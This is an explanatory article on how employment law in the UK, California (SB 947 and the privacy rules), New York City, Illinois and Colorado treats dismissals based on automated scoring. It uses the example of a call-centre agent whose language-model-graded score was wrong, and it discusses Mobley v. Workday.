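In misconduct cases, tribunals usually ask whether the employer genuinely believed the employee was guilty, had reasonable grounds for that belief, and had investigated as much as was reasonable. This test comes from *British Home Stores v Burchell*, a 1978 case about a shop worker suspected of dishonesty.

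Ines's team leader may well believe that Ines hung up on customers. But her only ground for believing it is a number that she hasn't checked, though she could have done so by reading the transcripts. The company would probably fail the second and third questions. Giving poor performance as the reason instead would help little, because a tribunal would still expect reasonable grounds, and would also want to know whether the company had told Ines what was wrong and given her a chance to improve.

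The tribunal asks whether the company's investigation and decision fell within the range open to a reasonable employer, rather than deciding for itself whether Ines hung up. A company that read all twenty transcripts, asked Ines for her account and still reached the wrong conclusion could therefore win. If nobody had checked the score, the company could lose even though the score was right.

In that second case, Ines might not receive much compensation. Tribunals can reduce it by the chance that a fair procedure would have led to the same result. If she lost £12,000 in pay and a tribunal thought there was a 75 per cent chance that the company would have dismissed her anyway, she would receive £3,000 for that loss. When the score was wrong, as here, the reduction should be small, because a proper check would have ended the run of low scores.

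Under this test, the employer has to explain what the manager knew and did, which comes close to showing whether the human review was real. The test's weakness is that it uses reasonable employers as the standard, so if most call centres came to rely on similar graders with little checking, tribunals might begin to accept that as normal.

In Great Britain, employees normally need two years' service before they can bring an ordinary unfair-dismissal claim. The Employment Rights Act 2025 cuts this to six months from 1 January 2027 and removes the cap on compensation for lost earnings. Somebody who started work in June 2026 will have protection as soon as the change takes effect, instead of in June 2028. Employers may respond by deciding within the first six months whether to keep a new recruit, which would give them fewer weeks of scores to go on. Northern Ireland has separate legislation,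 with a one-year period.

### What SB 947 requires

Employment in California remains at will, but from 1 July 2027 an employer must not rely "solely" on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this restriction into law on 30 September 2026 as SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. The enacted text is available in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

The act defines such a system as a computational process that produces a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, to assist or replace human judgement. The process can use AI, statistical modelling or data analytics, so Ines's weekly formula would probably count, as would the language model that marks her transcripts. Her employer might argue that the formula is only a calculator, which the act excludes.

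If an employer "primarily relies" on the system's output, it must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss the employee. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that flags an employee as chronically absent when her file shows she was on protected leave. Ines's final score was inaccurate because of the dropped calls. A score that ignored a phone outage would be incomplete, even if every number in it was correct.

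The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the June 2026 version, describes a duty to carry out an "independent investigation", which is harder than corroborating. The enacted text lets the reviewer corroborate using the data that went into the output, or other supporting information such as personnel files, colleagues' reviews and samples of work. The act sets no minimum for the reviewer's training or time.

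Some of this evidence may not be independent of the software. Ines's personnel file contains her earlier warning, which also came from a low score. Relevant online customer reviews can also count as evidence, but her customers' ratings already make up a quarter of her score. A reviewer may therefore learn almost nothing from finding that both agree with the software.

An employer that relied primarily on a system to make a decision must send the employee a separate, plain-language notice when it tells her of the decision. The notice must disclose that reliance, confirm that a person reviewed the decision and corroborated the output, name a contact, and explain that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. Ines could then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data. The June version would have given her a copy of twelve months of that data. She could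 spot the mistake from a description that mentioned two calls marked as hang-ups, but not from "call quality below standard".

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the act, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. The Commissioner's remedies also include reinstatement, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers. The act gives workers no direct right to sue, but National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that employees may try to bring claims through the Private Attorneys General Act, which lets them enforce parts of California's labour code for themselves and their colleagues.

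A $500 penalty does little to deter a single wrongful dismissal, but penalties for routine warnings could add up. Suppose that reviewing forty recommended warnings a week takes a manager ten hours and costs $400 at $40 an hour. If each unchecked warning counted as one violation, the penalties for that week would be $20,000. Skipping the review would then save money on average only if the chance of having to pay those penalties was below 2 per cent.

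SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, pay or scheduling, and it protects employees but not independent contractors. It also leaves employers free to dismiss people without a reason. If a reviewer finds that Ines's score is wrong, the company can't use it, but the act doesn't stop the company from dismissing her for a different lawful reason or for no reason.

### The veto of SB 7 and the arguments about its successor

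SB 947 is the second attempt by Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator. His first, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers about an automated system at least 30 days before using it for decisions such as hiring, promotion or dismissal, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. SB 7 also covered independent contractors and nearly every kind of employment decision, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*.

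Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that Newsom objected to the bill requiring notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". He also disliked its ban on using customer ratings as an automated system's main data, because employers could use those ratings to reward good workers. Finally, he wanted to see how California's new privacy rules worked before adding another law.

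McNerney left out the advance notices and the parts on job applicants from the start, and removed the limit on customer ratings during 2026. The bill also lost its coverage of contractors and its right for workers to sue. It seems likely that Newsom signed the result because it was narrower. He can't have been persuaded by evidence of how the privacy rules worked, because he signed before their main requirements on automated decisions took effect in January 2027.

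The bill's sponsor, the California Federation of Labor Unions, argued that employers were already letting software make serious decisions. It cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers, in which 60 per cent of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals. Of those, 20 per cent, or 12 per cent of all managers surveyed, let AI make final decisions without human input. These decisions could include raises, so the share who let AI dismiss people could be much smaller.

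Two cases that legislators heard about would probably fall outside the final act. *SB 947* (2026), by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, describes Ibrahim Diallo, who lost access to his workplace and three weeks' pay because a former manager hadn't renewed his contract in a new computer system. That system seems to have acted on a missing entry without scoring or recommending anything, so it may not meet the act's definition. The Assembly committee described delivery drivers who lost bonuses because AI cameras recorded them as at fault when other cars cut in front of them. The act covers discipline and dismissal, so those drivers would have to show that losing a bonus counts as discipline.

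Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would increase costs, invite lawsuits and discourage tools that could reduce bias. They particularly objected to an early version that required an investigation whenever a system "assists" with a decision, whether the system informed "1% or 99%" of it. The objection was fair, and the final wording largely addresses it. Local governments said their union agreements already let staff appeal. The act allows such agreements to replace its rules, but only if they explicitly waive the act and protect workers from algorithmic management.

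The cost argument is weaker against the final text than against SB 7. The act requires little more than reading the file, which a manager who is about to dismiss someone should probably do anyway. Most of the employer's extra work is keeping a record, writing the notice and answering requests for data.

### What "primarily relies" might mean

The duties to corroborate, send a notice and describe the data all depend on whether the employer "primarily" relied on the system. The act doesn't define the word, and National Law Review expects that courts will have to settle its meaning. Some summaries make the duty to corroborate sound broader than it is. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), a statement by Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes human verification whenever systems "assist" in a decision, which is the wording of the early version, not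 the final one.

Suppose a company's dismissal form gives 40 per cent of the weight to a software score, 35 per cent to a manager's appraisal and 25 per cent to attendance. The score is the largest factor but accounts for less than half of the result. If "primarily" means "more than anything else", the duties apply, but if it means "for the most part", they may not. Most managers don't use percentages, so a court would have to use emails, files and testimony to work out what influenced them.

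It could also ask what would have happened without the score. If Ines's team leader opens only the files of flagged workers, the software's flags determine whose job is at risk. The team leader might then base the dismissal on other evidence and say, perhaps truthfully, that the score was only her starting point, but she would never have looked for such evidence about a colleague who scored 70.1.

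An investigator with enough records could test such a claim by comparing workers just below the threshold with those just above it. Suppose 500 agents scored between 69 and 70, and another 500 between 70 and 71. The two groups' work should be almost equally good. If managers warned 450 of the first group and 10 of the second, being below 70 must explain nearly all of the difference, even if the managers say they considered everything. This would be good evidence of the company's general practice, but it would not prove what happened in Ines's case.

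The uncertainty gives employers an incentive to claim that the score was only one factor. An employer that takes this view sends no notice, so the employee may never learn that software was involved. The act partly addresses this by shifting the burden of proof, but only after someone has discovered the system. In a case over the duties to avoid sole reliance and to corroborate, once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause also appears to contain a drafting error, because it refers first to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and later to a "disciplinary or termination decision". A court would probably apply it to dismissals anyway, but an employer might argue otherwise.

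A cautious employer can avoid the question by corroborating every dismissal that software recommended and sending the notice each time.

### The human who takes a system out of California's privacy rules

On 24 July 2025, the board of the California Privacy Protection Agency adopted the rules that Newsom wanted to assess, according to the agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*. They apply to larger businesses, such as those with annual revenue above about $25 million, and to businesses that trade heavily in personal data. A covered business that automates a significant decision, such as a dismissal, must tell people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. One exception is for businesses that let people appeal to someone who can overturn the decision.

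These duties apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means it makes the decision "without human involvement". Under the definition, quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the human reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A business that provides such a reviewer is not subject to the rules on automated decisions.

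This test is clearer than anything in SB 947 and overlaps a good deal with the UK regulator's draft criteria for meaningful involvement. Ines's team leader had the authority to refuse the dismissal but analysed nothing, so the privacy rules would apply to the company.

The agency originally meant to cover more systems. A March 2024 draft by the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) included scores that a human reviewer used "as a primary factor" in a significant decision. The agency narrowed the definition in May 2025, after widespread criticism. The legislature has since brought back a similar idea for discipline and dismissal, so the two sets of rules now cover different situations:

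| How the employer dismisses people | Privacy rules on automated decisions | SB 947 |
|---|---|---|
| Software dismisses them by itself | Apply | Prohibited |
| Someone approves without analysing anything | Apply | Prohibited as sole reliance, or a failure to corroborate |
| A qualified reviewer examines the case but relies mainly on the score | Don't apply | Corroboration, notice and a description of the data |
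| A qualified reviewer treats the score as a minor factor | Don't apply | None of those duties |

In the third row, an employer that hires a competent reviewer has no further duties under the privacy rules on automated decisions, but it still has to notify the employee under SB 947. So Uber and Lyft weren't quite right when they told legislators that SB 947 would duplicate the privacy rules. In the last row, Ines might never hear about the score under either law.

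### How New York employers left a law's scope

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion but not dismissal. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The law leaves employers to judge for themselves whether a person or a tool makes the decision.

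The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, women have an impact ratio of 30/40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can comply while using a tool with a poor result, as long as it publishes that result.

The law applies only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement. If a company's recruiters look at a score alongside a CV and an interview, the company can conclude that the score doesn't carry the most weight. It then needs no audit and doesn't have to tell anyone how it reached that conclusion.

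For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, so the missing documents don't prove that they broke the law. But neither the students nor job applicants could tell whether an employer had no such tool, had decided its tool fell outside the law, or was ignoring the law.

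The city's enforcement didn't settle the question either. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases.

SB 947 could have the same problem, since a Californian employer is also the first to judge how far it relied on the software. The bill's rule on the burden of proof should help, and a dismissed employee has more reason to complain than an applicant who never hears back. A simple improvement would be to require employers to disclose every system whose output the decision-maker had in front of them, however little weight they gave it. Employers would no longer benefit from playing down the software's role, but they would have to send more notices, which was one of Newsom's objections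 to SB 7.

### Discrimination law and *Mobley v. Workday*

Employers can less easily avoid discrimination law by involving a person in the decision. California's civil rights rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, cover employers that use algorithms or other data processing, even if they only "facilitate" human decisions about recruitment, hiring and promotion, according to Mondaq's *California Adopts New Employment AI Regulations Effective October 1, 2025*. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) describes the rules as clarifying how existing law applies to AI. Akin's *California Civil Rights Council Approves Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) reports that employers must keep employment records, including data from automated decisions, for at least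 four years. Workers might need those records to show a pattern of discrimination.

An employer can be liable without intending to discriminate. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group and the employer can't justify it. For example, if transcription errors lowered the scores of agents with foreign accents, those agents could have a claim based on national origin even if the manager who approved their dismissals had no prejudice.

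*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether the company that supplies the software can be liable too. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them turned him down. He says one rejection arrived at 1.50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023.

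Workday's main defence was that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Federal discrimination laws cover agents of an employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A supplier of spreadsheets wouldn't be an agent, because a spreadsheet doesn't take part in choosing whom to reject. The judge dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally.

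In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age-discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action. People aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 could ask to join. Two months later she ruled that this included applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. Workday then argued that the disparate-impact provision of the age-discrimination law protects existing employees and not applicants, as two federal appeals courts had held in other cases. She reportedly rejected that argument in March 2026.

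None of these rulings decides whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. Workday denies that they did, and Mobley will have to show how the tools' recommendations affected older applicants across many employers that may have used the software differently. But the 2024 ruling gives suppliers a reason to test their products, because they can't count on escaping a lawsuit by saying that a customer made the final decision.

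The federal government has become less likely to bring such cases itself. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The order didn't change the statutes, so people like Mobley can still sue.

### Colorado, Illinois and the federal government

National Law Review lists Colorado, Connecticut, Illinois, New York City and Texas as other places with laws on automated employment decisions. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force from 1 January 2026, requires employers to notify workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. It bars employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. It doesn't require a person to review these decisions, so an employer could let software dismiss Ines if the employer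 had notified her and the software didn't discriminate.

Colorado passed a more ambitious law in 2024. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in important decisions, required reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and gave people an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, and in 2026 they turned to a narrower replacement with a start date of 1 January 2027. Employers in Colorado should check which text applies.

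The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI separately. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considered too burdensome. Supporters of a single federal standard argue that companies can't sensibly follow fifty different laws. Opponents reply that removing state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave workers with very little protection.

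Only Congress or a court can displace a state law, so an executive order can't repeal one. National Law Review's account of SB 947 describes California as acting "amid federal inaction". Employers should therefore prepare for the July 2027 start date, though a lawsuit or a new federal law could still change it.

### Ines's dismissal in three places

The same dismissal has very different consequences depending on where Ines works. The table applies if no union contract covers her, she has worked for her employer long enough to bring a UK claim, and the Californian dismissal takes place after 1 July 2027.

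| | At-will state with no AI law | California | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the employer need a reason? | No | No | Yes |
| Must anyone check the score? | No | Yes, if the employer primarily relied on it | Yes, as part of a reasonable investigation |
| What can she find out? | Whatever the employer chooses to tell her | That software was used, and a description of her data | The case against her, and her data on request |
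| Who can act on the mistake? | Nobody, unless another law applies | The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor | Ines, in an employment tribunal |
| What is the likely result? | The dismissal stands | A penalty, and possibly her job back | Compensation, and occasionally her job back |

In the at-will state, Ines could prove that both lines had dropped and still have no claim. She would need evidence that the grader disadvantaged a protected group, or that the company's real reason for dismissing her was unlawful. She would struggle to find either without access to her colleagues' scores. She could probably claim unemployment benefit, since missing a target isn't normally misconduct. Her best chance of getting her job back would be to persuade someone at the company to reconsider.

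In California, the team leader's one-minute approval would almost certainly be illegal, because the company relied either solely on the software or primarily on it without corroboration. The company would also have to send Ines a notice stating that a person had corroborated the score, which would be false. If she then asked for a description of her data and learned about the two hang-ups, she could complain to the Labor Commissioner, and the company couldn't lawfully punish her for doing so. But if the team leader had read the transcripts, found the mistake and dismissed Ines anyway because the team was overstaffed, SB 947 would have given her no remedy.

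In the UK, the company would have to justify that second decision too. Redundancy can be a fair reason, but the company would have to show that it really needed fewer agents, consult Ines and choose fairly between her and her colleagues. On the original facts, she would have a strong claim, because the company dismissed her without a reasonable investigation. She could also use the UK's data protection safeguards if the team leader's approval didn't count as meaningful human involvement. Unlike the EU's rules for platform workers, UK law doesn't require a human to make the dismissal decision, but an employer that let software decide alone would find it very hard to prove that it had investigated.

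If Ines had let her earlier warning stand because it seemed too minor to fight, the company could still rely on it when dismissing her. Tribunals don't usually reopen a previous warning unless the employer gave it in bad faith or it was plainly inappropriate, so she would have done better to ask for the transcripts when she received it.
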